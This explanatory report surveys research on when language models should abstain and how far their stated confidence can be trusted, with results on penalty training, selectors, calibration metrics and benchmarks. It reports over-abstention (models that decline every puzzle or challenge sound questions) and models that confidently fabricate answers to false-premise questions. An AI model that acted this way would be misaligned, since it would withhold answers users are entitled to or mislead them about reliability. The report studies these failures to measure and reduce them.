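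Researchers first trained Qwen3-1.7B, a very small open model, on 80,000 logic puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. With no penalty for wrong answers, the model almost never abstained and got about 15% of puzzles wrong. With penalties of 1 to 5 points, errors fell below 2%, and the model declined 60% to 95% of the hard puzzles but only 5% to 10% of the easy ones. With a penalty of 20, it declined every puzzle. Because the model and puzzles stayed the same, these results are more direct evidence that scoring affects willingness to guess than the benchmark survey is.

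On competition mathematics with a somewhat larger model, a penalty of 10 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75% of problems. The model abstained on 34% of the problems, and right answers fell from about 89% to 63%.

Mohamadi and colleagues also asked a model trained on puzzles again whenever it abstained, which raised its accuracy from 77.5% to 92.5%. This works for puzzles because each has a solution. With a malformed query, every repeat is another chance to get a wrong answer. If a model answers such a query 10% of the time, ten independent tries would produce at least one answer 65% of the time.

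The reward for abstaining is hard to tune. *TIAR* (2026) notes that a common scheme, +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, fixes the confidence threshold for answering at 50%, whatever the use. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) reports an attempt to vary the threshold by changing the reward for abstaining. When abstaining scored −1, the same as a wrong answer, models answered nearly everything. At −0.9, the share of questions they answered dropped abruptly, and raising the reward further made little difference.

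*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* explains why training can end with a model that always abstains. The model learns by comparing its attempts. Once it abstains almost every time, it produces hardly any successful attempts to learn from, and the pressure to try again nearly vanishes. The proposed remedy, GracefulRL, uses logarithms to give rare successes much more weight:

objective = (1 − *c*) × log P(right) + *c* × log P(not wrong)

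Here *c* is the degree of caution, from 0 to 1, and "not wrong" includes abstaining. As the chance of a right answer approaches zero, the first term falls without limit, which pushes the model back toward solving problems.

The researchers trained one 4-billion-parameter model at five levels of caution, each with its own instruction, such as "Be quite careful and avoid guessing." On problems from AIME, a hard American mathematics competition, the most cautious instruction cut wrong answers from 79.1% of problems under the least cautious instruction to 8.9%, and cut right answers by only 3.1 percentage points. The least cautious setting was right on at most 20.9% of problems, so the most cautious was right on at most 17.8%, and at least a third of the answers it gave were wrong. A caution level of 0.8, if applied as a threshold, would allow a fifth to be wrong.

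Caution does not always lower a model's success rate. The researchers also trained a model to play Minesweeper, a game in which one wrong move ends play. With a moderate reward for stopping safely, the model solved 77% of boards instead of 67% and lost 6% instead of 17%. They suggest that avoiding risky moves kept more boards solvable.

### A separate answer selector

A developer can also leave the answering model unchanged and train a separate selector to decide which answers to show. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches on Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters.

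Their simplest filter is a prompt to the original model to judge whether its proposed answer is true, followed by a comparison of the scores the model assigns to the words "True" and "False". They converted the difference between the scores into a probability using 500 trivia questions with known answers. The system shows an answer only if this probability exceeds the threshold. The learned selector is a copy of the model that they trained on 8,000 of the original model's answers, each marked right or wrong, and then calibrated the same way.

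They tested both on 2,000 questions from TriviaQA and 500 from NQ-Open, a collection of real Google queries. The table averages results at thresholds of 65% and 85%. The score is a rescaled form of the penalty rule above, so always abstaining scores zero.

| Method | TriviaQA coverage | TriviaQA answers wrong | TriviaQA score | NQ-Open coverage | NQ-Open answers wrong | NQ-Open score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
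| Threshold stated in the prompt | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 | 57.1% | 74.1% | −0.279 |
| Original model's own filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −0.031 |
| Learned selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.042 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −0.012 |

On TriviaQA, averaged over the two thresholds, the selector let through more answers than the original filter, and a smaller share of them were wrong. At the 65% threshold, both methods answered about 40% of questions, and the selector reduced the share of wrong answers from 23% to 16%. Almost all of the extra coverage came at the 85% threshold, where the original filter let through two answers out of 2,000 and the selector let through 21%.

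On NQ-Open, the selector did better than the filter but worse than always abstaining. At the 65% threshold, it could have gotten up to 35% of its answers wrong without losing points overall, but 46% were marked wrong. Terven and colleagues had calibrated the selector on trivia, and its probabilities were not accurate for a different kind of question. The automatic grader also rejected some right answers because they were worded differently, and a review of 150 responses found 40 such cases. Correcting them brought the NQ-Open score closer to zero but did not show that answering was better than abstaining.

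In 12 runs, Terven and colleagues also trained the answering model itself with penalties. The gains from their changes to the method varied too much between runs for them to tell whether any change helped.

### Measuring over-abstention

A model that declines every question makes no errors, so a low error rate alone is not evidence of good judgment. Over-abstention means declining questions the model could have answered correctly. An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, test the model before abstention training and label the questions it gets right "known" and the ones it gets wrong "unknown". After training, the model should still answer the known questions and decline the unknown ones. Over-abstention is measured as the share of known questions that it declines.

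The F1 score for abstention is high only if the model declines a large share of unknown questions and a large share of its abstentions fall on unknown questions. A similar F1 score covers answering, and a third score combines the two.

A model can score well on abstention even when training has made it much less useful. On a collection of Google queries, one existing training method gave Llama 3 8B the highest abstention score of the methods compared, 74 out of 100, but reduced its accuracy from 37.1% to 10.3%. A related method reduced its accuracy on TriviaQA from 68.4% to 26.3%, so the model no longer correctly answered at least 61% of the questions it had previously got right. An and Xu's own method kept TriviaQA accuracy at 61.7%. It samples ten answers and rewards the model for expressing confidence only in answers that at least half of the samples share.

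The known-unknown split also has a weakness, because a question the model answered with a lucky guess before training counts as known. The split doesn't apply to malformed queries. Tests that use them need sound questions for comparison, as in the Arctic experiment, because a model that abstains on malformed queries may abstain often on sound ones too.

The same caveat applies to the GracefulRL model's results on AbstentionBench. The researchers tested it on 8,220 prompts from 20 datasets, of which 44.7% were unanswerable. Its average F1 score for abstention rose from 0.47 at a low level of caution to 0.68 at the highest, compared with 0.59 for an ordinary chat model of the same size. But a model that declined every prompt would score 0.62 on the pooled set. The published scores are averages across datasets, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests 0.68 is a modest result.

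### Why training needs realistic unanswerable questions

The GracefulRL model was trained only on mathematics problems, so whatever it learned about unanswerable questions carried over from problems that were merely too hard. In *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how far developers can make up for what such training misses by adjusting the threshold afterward.

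Researchers trained small classifiers on the internal activity of two open models to predict whether a passage answers a question. They trained one version on realistic unanswerable examples, such as a question about the Western Bloc paired with a passage about the Eastern Bloc, and the other on the same questions with the passage deleted. They then recalibrated both versions on the same set of realistic examples.

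The first version still did better. On one set of questions, its AUROC for separating answerable from unanswerable questions was 0.947 with the Qwen model, compared with 0.923 for the version trained on blanks. Recalibration cannot raise the AUROC in this case, because it changes the probability assigned to each score but not the order of the scores. If an unanswerable question scores 0.8 and an answerable one scores 0.7, any threshold that accepts the answerable question also accepts the unanswerable one.

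Easy examples of missing input prepared the model poorly for input that was present but did not fit, as had happened with the model trained on black images.

When Zhang and colleagues used the classifiers to decide which answers to keep, the version trained on realistic examples, which ranked answers better, kept more right answers but also more answers to unanswerable questions. Its overall score was higher by about 4 points out of 100 for one model and 2 for the other. An operator who is mainly worried about answers to malformed queries might still prefer the other version, or a stricter threshold.

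### Coverage against error

The tradeoff is easiest to see on a graph with coverage, the share of questions the model answers, on the horizontal axis and the error rate among those answers on the vertical axis. As coverage falls, the model drops its least certain answers first. The error rate falls too if the model's confidence is informative, but stays flat if confidence is unrelated to accuracy, because the model then drops right and wrong answers in equal proportion.

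The competition mathematics results give three points on such a graph, each from a separately trained model:

| Penalty in training | Coverage | Given answers that are wrong | Right answers per 100 problems | Wrong answers per 100 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 100% | 11.4% | 88.6 | 11.4 |
| 1 | 94% | 6.7% | 87.6 | 6.25 |
| 10 | 66% | 4.2% | 62.9 | 2.75 |

The first step gives up one right answer per 100 problems and avoids about five wrong ones. The second gives up 25 more right answers to avoid 3.5 wrong ones, which is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more harm than seven right answers do good.

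Changing the threshold moves a system along its risk-coverage curve, while a better selector lowers the curve. On TriviaQA at the 65% threshold, for example, a better one reduced errors with almost no change in coverage. No selector can bring the error rate at full coverage below the share of queries that are malformed. If 10% of queries are malformed, a system that answers every query is wrong at least 10% of the time.

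An operator can also start by choosing an acceptable error rate. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses coverage at risk, the largest share of questions a system can answer while keeping its error rate within a limit the user chooses. The NQ-Open results show why the operator should measure this on queries like their own, including some malformed ones.

### Who should set the threshold

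The threshold depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with the benefit of a right one, and a developer cannot know this for every use. Mohamadi and colleagues suggest a penalty of 100 for medical diagnosis and 1 for homework help, which correspond to thresholds of 99% and 50%. They also account for the effort of checking an answer.

A single confidence threshold for all of medicine would be too crude, partly because abstaining may also do harm. Suppose a wrong answer loses 3 points, but an abstention loses 1 point because treatment has to start at once. Answering then scores better on average when confidence is above 50%, instead of 75%. A hospital should therefore set a threshold for each task, with a higher one for a suggested drug dose than for a draft appointment letter. It should do this with the clinicians who will act on the answers and with people who can speak for patients.

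The lawyer who signs a legal document is responsible for its errors and is best placed to set the threshold. A low threshold is reasonable for a list of possible precedents if the lawyer will look up each one. Advice that a client will act on without further checks needs a much higher threshold, and the client should have a say in how much risk to accept.

A detective should not set the threshold for a police search, because the detective benefits from more leads while the harm from a wrong one falls mostly on the person arrested. British police forces, for example, lobbied to keep a biased face search. A legislature, court or independent oversight board should set a minimum threshold that police can raise but not lower.

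## What a language model's stated confidence tells its reader

A 75% threshold for answering is useful only if answers given at 75% confidence are right about 75% of the time. With language models, "confidence" can refer to four different signals:

- the probability the model assigned to its own words, which some software reports for each token
- a number the model gives when asked how sure it is
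- the tone of the answer, from "clearly" to "I'm not sure, but"
- agreement, either among repeated answers from one model or among different models

*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) distinguishes confidence in one answer from uncertainty, which is the spread of the model's possible answers to a question. A stated 85% applies to one answer, but a reader can see the spread by asking the same question ten times.

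Token probabilities measure how likely the wording was, which can differ from how likely the answer is to be true. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) had planned to compare these probabilities with accuracy but ran into a problem with models that reason in writing. Once a model has written "therefore the answer should be: C", it is very likely to give C as its final answer, however weak its reasoning was. Some companies also don't release token probabilities.

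Agreement among repeated answers can also mislead. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) reports that most confidence measures fell as the number of correct answers to a question rose, even though models answered those questions correctly more often. A model asked to name a Portuguese city might alternate between Lisbon and Porto and seem unsure, although both answers are correct.

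A model's stated confidence can also conflict with its token probabilities. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters stated near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right, while a measure based on token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones much better. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a possible explanation, reporting that in the models it examined, the internal activity that tracked accuracy was almost unrelated to the activity behind the stated confidence.

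### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort a model's answers into bins by confidence and find the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of answers that were right. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

ECE = sum over all bins of (*n* ÷ *N*) × |share right − average confidence|

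Here *n* is the number of answers in a bin and *N* is the total. In this made-up example, a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 40 (80%) | 10 points | 0.05 |
| 60% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 0 points | 0 |
| 20% | 20 | 2 (10%) | 10 points | 0.02 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.07, so stated confidence differs from accuracy by 7 percentage points on average. The figure doesn't show whether the model was overconfident or underconfident, and it can change if researchers draw the confidence bins differently.

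A low ECE also does not guarantee that confidence is useful. As *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out, a model that gives every answer a confidence equal to its overall accuracy has an ECE of zero. If the model in the example had marked all 100 answers 60%, its calibration would have been perfect, but a reader would not have known which answers to check.

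The Brier score and AUROC can both reveal this. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. The model in the table scores 0.177, and would score 0.24 if it stated 60% confidence in every answer. Earlier sections used AUROC for telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones, but it can also measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

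### Recent models on ordinary questions

Studies from 2022 found that language models could state well-calibrated confidence with suitable prompts, but later studies often found them overconfident. More recent measurements vary widely by model and task.

Michael and colleagues tested 11 models, including Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, on six sets of questions. The models stated an average confidence of 88% and were right 79% of the time. The models were most overconfident on hard questions, as were the students comparing fingerprints.

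One set of questions varied the difficulty while keeping the task the same. Models had to guess the age at which a person would die, given their sex and a minimum age, and state the chance that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The researchers calculated the true chance from US life tables. For guesses within one year, the models stated 34% on average when the true chance was about 10%. For guesses within 20 years, they stated 81% when it was 92%. Models trained to reason did much better on this task, with an average expected calibration error of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the others.

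ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions about spatial reasoning, exact calculation, the wording of well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Right answers | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 77% | 0.067 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 0.069 |
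| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 83% | 0.086 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75% | 0.141 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 0.198 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55% | 0.344 |
| One human volunteer with internet access | 71% | 0.053 |

An operator cannot infer a model's calibration from its accuracy or release date. Claude Opus 4.5 was about as accurate as Opus 4.6, but its expected calibration error was twice as high. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was one of the newest models and by far the worst calibrated. Five of the 15 models had worse Brier scores than someone who guessed at random and reported 25% confidence each time.

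### When some questions have no right answer

Suppose a model's confidence is perfectly calibrated on valid questions, so that answers marked 80% are right 80% of the time. If a quarter of the answers marked 80% respond to malformed questions, the share that are right is

0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60

The same mark now means 60%, although the model is just as good at answering valid questions as before.

A lower base rate has the same kind of effect on a witness's confidence. In the Houston comparison, though, it barely changed the accuracy of high-confidence identifications, because witnesses seldom named an innocent suspect with high confidence. A model's confidence is similarly robust only if the model seldom gives high confidence to its answers to malformed questions. The table shows how often an answer marked 80% would be right, depending on how often the model gives that mark to answers to malformed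 questions.

| Share of all queries that are malformed | Marked 80% as often as valid ones | Half as often | A tenth as often |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 72% | 76% | 79% |
| 25% | 60% | 69% | 77% |
| 50% | 40% | 53% | 73% |

Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, ran an experiment much like a culprit-absent lineup. Five models answered 500 four-option questions from Indian medical entrance exams and stated their confidence. The researchers then replaced the right option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer", asked again, and counted that option as correct. Results for four of the models follow.

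| | GPT-5 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right option present: average confidence | 81% | 91% | 90% | 99% |
| Right option present: ECE | 0.040 | 0.119 | 0.193 | 0.489 |
| Right option present: wrong with confidence above 80% | 3% | 18% | 25% | 50% |
| Right option removed: chose "insufficient information" | 19% | 38% | 37% | 24% |
| Right option removed: average confidence | 69% | 86% | 87% | 99.8% |
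| Right option removed: ECE | 0.600 | 0.486 | 0.491 | 0.760 |
| Right option removed: wrong with confidence above 80% | 19% | 43% | 42% | 76% |

GPT-5 was the best calibrated of these models on the original questions, which all had a right answer, but its expected calibration error (ECE) rose fifteenfold on the altered questions, which had none. It chose a wrong option for 81% of the altered questions, but it stated confidence above 80% in only about a quarter of those choices, compared with more than two thirds for GPT-4o. A reader who ignored every GPT-5 answer with confidence of 80% or below would have avoided most of these errors. That reader would probably have discarded many right answers too, since GPT-5's average confidence on the original questions was only 81%.

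The experiment somewhat overstates the models' failure, because "insufficient information" was not quite the right reply. The questions contained as much information as before, and a careful student would have looked for "none of these". GPT-5's steady confidence on the original questions was also appropriate, because those questions had no missing details and it still got 84% of them right under the strongest warning about missing details. Tahermazandarani and colleagues count it against the models that such a warning hardly changed their confidence on these questions.

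### Strange questions and ordinary ones

Models sometimes lower their confidence when they cannot know the answer. One unknowable question from ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked for the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on April 1, 2026. On such questions, the better models typically gave 25%, the right figure for a blind guess among four options. The prompt helped by explaining that 25 meant guessing at random. The question also sounds unanswerable to anyone who was not in Madrid that day.

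False premises in ordinary-sounding questions are harder to detect. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) tested five small open models, with 2 to 14 billion parameters, on 1,000 real questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Half of the questions rested on a false premise. Confidence based on token probabilities separated these from the sound questions little better than guessing, with an AUROC between 0.49 and 0.58. The same kind of confidence was a better guide to whether an answer was right, with an AUROC between 0.64 and 0.84 on a different set of questions.

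One of the models, Gemma 2 2B, also answered questions about real and invented countries, and its confidence separated the two well (AUROC 0.90). Wagner's explanation is that the model is less confident about names it recognizes as fictional. That would also fit the kiosk result, but the evidence comes from one small model.

Asking the models whether a question's premise was sound helped only a little on the Reddit questions. Four of the five models reached an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.67, and the fifth did worse than guessing. Wagner then told Llama 3.1 8B to point out any false assumption instead of answering. It challenged 74% of the false premises but also 57% of the sound questions. About a quarter of the forum's questions have a false premise, so only about 30% of the model's challenges would be justified there. When Wagner gave the instruction only for questions that a classifier had flagged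 from the model's internal activity, the model challenged 42% of the false premises and 14% of the sound questions. These figures weaken the case for first asking a small model whether the premise is sound, at least for questions without an unfamiliar name.

Two other studies of open or small models found worse results. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), an on-device model made up answers to 69% of 110 questions with false premises. On separate factual questions, its confidence was close to 100% almost regardless of accuracy. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) reports that models from four open families gave higher confidence to fabrications than to correct answers, with an AUROC of 0.28 to 0.36. A reader would have done better by trusting the less confident answer. Neither result shows how the leading commercial models behave, and GPT-5's lower confidence on the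 altered medical questions suggests some do better.

A model's stated confidence adds little when its answer is an outright "I don't know". *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) notes that stated confidence is almost always near zero for such answers, but that models from several families give wrong answers with high stated confidence.

### What readers think the model knows

Most users see no numerical measure of the model's confidence, so they judge an answer by how it reads. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well this works with 301 American participants. Each participant saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, which are all old now.

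The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. Participants who read the models' usual explanations scored only 0.59 to 0.60, slightly better than guessing. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also overestimated how often the models were right.

The researchers had the models explain some answers at full length, typically 64 to 115 words, and others in 24 to 34 words. A third version gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". Participants trusted the long explanations most, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones with them (0.54) than with the bare phrase (0.57). An operator who asks for a fuller explanation may become more confident without getting better at spotting mistakes.

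Participants gave lower estimates after "I am not sure" than after "I am sure". In the cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal probability, they were considerably better at judging the answers, but their own answers to the questions did not improve. They could tell that an answer was doubtful, but most didn't know enough to give a better one.

Readers who doubt an AI's answer can say they don't know, but having an AI answer available makes them less likely to do so. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the team's uniform color in *Bend It Like Beckham*, choosing questions that their AI model almost always got wrong. In the first of five experiments, participants without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those who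 could consult it declined 6%. In another experiment, access to AI raised average confidence from about 30 to 76 and reduced the share of right answers from 28% to 10%.

Financial incentives made participants with AI somewhat more willing to decline questions. When they gained or lost ten cents per answer and saw a reminder before every question, they declined 8% of the questions instead of 2%. Participants without AI declined 41% under the same stakes. The experiments show that an operator cannot count on readers to say "I don't know" when the model should have, but they do not show how AI affects accuracy in ordinary use, because the researchers chose questions that would produce bad advice.

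### Does showing uncertainty help?

A confidence score on each answer seems an obvious remedy. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini. Half the answers were wrong, and participants could follow links or search the web before deciding. One group saw no uncertainty information, and three others saw it in different forms.

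| What participants saw | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty information | 67% | 66% |
| One score for the whole answer | 66% | 62% |
| A score for each reasoning step | 67% | 65% |
| Highlighting on uncertain words | 73% | 65% |

None of the three ways of showing uncertainty significantly improved accuracy. A single score made participants slightly less confident in their own answers, but they still accepted about as many of the AI's answers. Highlighting uncertain words significantly increased agreement with the AI. Scores for each reasoning step discouraged participants from checking, and they opened links for 32% of the questions instead of 56%. A detailed display of uncertainty may make readers think someone has already checked the answer.

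These results are consistent with those of Steyvers and colleagues. Villavicencio and colleagues used the scores GPT-4o mini produced, without selecting questions for which the scores were accurate. A warning that appears almost as often on right answers as on wrong ones cannot help much, however clearly the interface displays it. In the earlier experiments, the wording helped when it matched an informative probability.

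The exact wording of a hedge also matters. Villavicencio and colleagues describe an earlier study in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than the impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." did. *PaperTrail* (2026) summarizes other experiments in which highlighting uncertain words reduced overreliance but often slowed people down, and did not reliably help them rely on the right answers.

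### Why a second model is not a second witness

An operator who distrusts one model's confidence may ask another model the same question, and a matching answer seems to confirm the first. *Shared Imagination* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) tested how often models agree on questions that have no correct answer.

In one study, 13 models from the GPT, Claude, Mistral and Llama families were prompted to write multiple-choice questions about made-up concepts and mark one option as correct. One question asked which two particles take part in the "Peterson interaction", which does not exist in physics. Other models, or the same model in a new session, then answered the questions with the options shuffled. The 8,840 questions covered 17 subjects, from mathematics to religion.

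Guessing among four options would match the marked answer 25% of the time. When the question writer had invented a question directly, the answering models chose the marked answer 54% of the time on average. When the writer had first written a textbook-style paragraph about the concept and based the question on it, the models chose the marked answer 86% of the time, although they never saw the paragraph. These rates exclude cases where a model declined to answer. Models also declined less often when the question was based on a paragraph. Claude 3 Opus answered 87% of those questions and 44% of the others.

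Some of the agreement came from clues in the questions. The marked answer was often the longest option, and Zhou and colleagues themselves picked it on 35% of the simpler questions and 55% of the paragraph-based ones by guessing sensibly. The models did much better. The pattern also persisted when the researchers removed the options and let models write their own answers. The researchers suggest that similar training data and methods lead models to invent similar things.

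Suppose an operator thinks there is a 50% chance that a concept is real. If a second model would agree with the first 90% of the time for a real concept and 86% of the time for an invented one, agreement raises that chance to only about 51%, because it multiplies the odds by 0.90 ÷ 0.86, or about 1.05. The 90% is an assumption and the 86% comes from questions that models wrote, so the calculation only illustrates how weak agreement may be as evidence. The examiners' agreement on Brandon Mayfield's fingerprint was weak evidence for a similar reason.

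The models in this study date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may decline such questions more often. Asking the second model a different question may also work better. Zhou and colleagues found that the models recognized a concept as fictional more often when asked directly, in a yes-or-no question, than when choosing among four answers.

Disagreement between answers is more informative than agreement. The SimpleQA safeguard, which withheld answers that differed between two tries, showed this. A model that gives the same answer twice may be repeating a mistake, and two models may make the same one.

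### When the number is worth reading

Stated confidence is most useful after the operator has established that the question is valid. If the question names a drug or statute, that means finding it in a source other than a language model. If the question refers to an attached scan, that means confirming that the right file arrived. Stated confidence can then help the operator judge whether the answer is right.

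The operator should ask for the model's confidence along with its first answer, before anyone reacts to it, for the same reason that police record a witness's confidence at once. Earlier experiments showed that advice and seeing its own previous answer can both change a model's confidence. The method described earlier, presenting the answer as the user's, had its largest effect on some of the wrong answers in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*. Models gave these answers a confidence near zero when they were attributed to a user, but up to 60% when they were attributed to the model itself.

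The operator also needs to know how often answers with the same stated confidence have been right on similar queries. A law firm could collect past questions with known answers, record the model's stated confidence for each, and count how many answers at each level were right. Small samples give only a rough figure. If 40 of 50 answers marked 80% are right, the true rate could plausibly be from about 69% to 91%. If 160 of 200 are right, the range narrows to about 74% to 86%.

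The firm should put malformed questions, such as ones about cases that do not exist, through the same test and count them separately. It can then measure how often an answer marked 80% is right when the question is valid, and how often the model marks an answer 80% when no answer can be right. If the firm also estimates how many of its everyday queries are malformed, it can work out what 80% means in its own use, as in the table above. It needs to repeat the test when it changes models, since even Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 differed by a factor of two in calibration error.
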